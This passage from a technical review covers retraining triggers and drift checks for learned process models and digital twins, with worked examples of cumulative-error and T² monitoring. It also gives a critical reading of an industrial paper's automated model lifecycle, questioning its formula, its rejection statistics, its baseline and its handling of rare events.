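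*Slack More, Predict Better* (2026), which concerns software that estimates product quality, suggests retraining when an error measure stays above a threshold for several periods in a row, or when performance falls by a set percentage from a recent baseline. Rebello and colleagues add up the deviations instead, so that a small error that persists eventually counts as much as a large one. For a measure *y* that should stay low, with a reference value *r*, the total after *n* periods is

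$$I(n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\left(0,\; \frac{y_i - r}{r}\right)$$

Suppose the simulator's average error for the base temperature was 0.5 °C at acceptance, and the team has decided to retest when the total reaches 150%.

| Week | Average error | Excess over 0.5 °C | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 °C | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.6 °C | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.5 °C | 0% | 20% |
| 4 | 0.7 °C | 40% | 60% |
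| 5 | 0.7 °C | 40% | 100% |
| 6 | 0.8 °C | 60% | 160% |

The check triggers a retest in week 6, when an alarm set at 1 °C would not yet have gone off. However, good weeks never reduce the total. If the weekly error varies at random by about 10% around an unchanged average, the total grows by about 4% a week and reaches 150% after 38 weeks without any drift. The team can prevent this by counting good weeks as negative, subtracting 10 percentage points every week and keeping the total from falling below zero. In the example, the total would then be 110% in week 6 and would pass 150% in week 7 if the error stayed at 0.8 °C.

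Some changes show up only in a combination of measures. Mallick and colleagues collect several performance measures in a vector *z* and calculate its distance from a record of good operation with mean *μ* and covariance *Σ*:

$$T^2 = (z-\mu)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu)$$

The covariance describes how the measures normally vary together. On the tower, steam use rises when the feed is cold. If the correlation between steam use and feed coldness is 0.9, a week with steam use 1.5 standard deviations above average and feed 1.5 standard deviations colder than average scores 2.4. A week with the same steam use but feed 1.5 standard deviations warmer than average scores 45. Separate checks on steam use and feed temperature would give the same results for both weeks.

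*Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (Domberg and Schildbach, 2026) describes a method in which prediction error triggers retraining automatically, tested on a simulated four-legged robot and a real model vehicle. On the tower, a person should look for the cause before any retraining, because a drifting thermometer also increases the error, and the remedy is to repair it rather than retrain the network.

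### Automatic retraining in car-parts factories

Gu, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control*, describe a system that automates the whole cycle. It has run in factories that make polymer parts for cars since 2023, and manages more than 200 pairs of models on ten production lines. Each pair consists of a learned digital twin and a controller trained on it. The cycle has seven stages:

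1. Software extracts plant data and checks its quality.
2. It trains several candidate twins.
3. It tests them on production runs kept out of training and selects the best. If none passes, it tries once more with other data, then leaves the process to PID control.
4. It trains several controllers on the chosen twin.
5. It tests those and selects the best, or again leaves the process to PID control.
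6. It installs the winner, with PID control still running in parallel.
7. A weekly check looks for drift, equipment changes and new data, and starts the next cycle if needed.

Each product goes through an average of 3.2 retraining cycles a quarter. Equipment or process changes trigger 68% of these cycles, and worse performance triggers the rest. Of the retrained models, 22% fail their tests.

The score for choosing a controller includes what Gu and colleagues call an operator-trust gate. Half the weight goes to a penalty for proposing setpoints that differ from those the plant used. The penalty may keep the controller where the twin is most accurate, but it also penalises improvements that operators haven't thought of. As published, the formula averages the differences before taking the absolute value, so a controller whose setpoints are above the plant's half the time and below them the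 other half could avoid the penalty.

According to the paper's abstract, without this gate operators reject 23% of controllers that pass the accuracy thresholds. The figure comes from six months at one factory, where the gate was switched off and operators overrode controllers already in service. It doesn't match the sample of 15 controllers, since three rejections would be 20% and four would be 27%. Even if the true count was three, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 48%. The paper includes no rejection rate with the gate on, so it's unclear how much the gate helped.

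The production results also need careful interpretation. Gu and colleagues report process capability, the distance from the average to the nearest specification limit divided by three standard deviations.

| Control | Average process capability | Change from uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Uncontrolled | 2.63 | – |
| Tuned PID | 3.05 | 16% |
| Learned controller | 3.37–3.81 | 28–45% |

The headline gain of 28–45% is measured against an uncontrolled baseline, which is a run of the company's own digital twin. The gain over tuned PID, the fairer comparison, is 10–25%. Both kinds of control had a constraint-violation rate of 0%, so the extra capability may have had little practical value. On average, the twin predicted the direction of change correctly only 78% of the time.

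All five authors work for Liveline Technologies, which sells the system and funded the work. They say the figures come from internal dashboards and have had no outside audit. They report no safety incidents attributed to the learned controllers, but don't say how many hours those controllers ran or how many upsets they encountered.

The cycle is a good model for tracking versions and for refusing to install a controller whose twin has failed, but it is much weaker on rare events. The software removes outliers before training, and a dataset can lose up to 80% of its samples and still qualify. The twin's error measure is a median, so nearly half the predictions could be badly wrong without affecting it. On the tower, a retrained network could pass all these tests even if it could no longer handle a loss of feed. The team would have to add its simulated upsets between the fifth and sixth stages,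 followed by a period in shadow mode.
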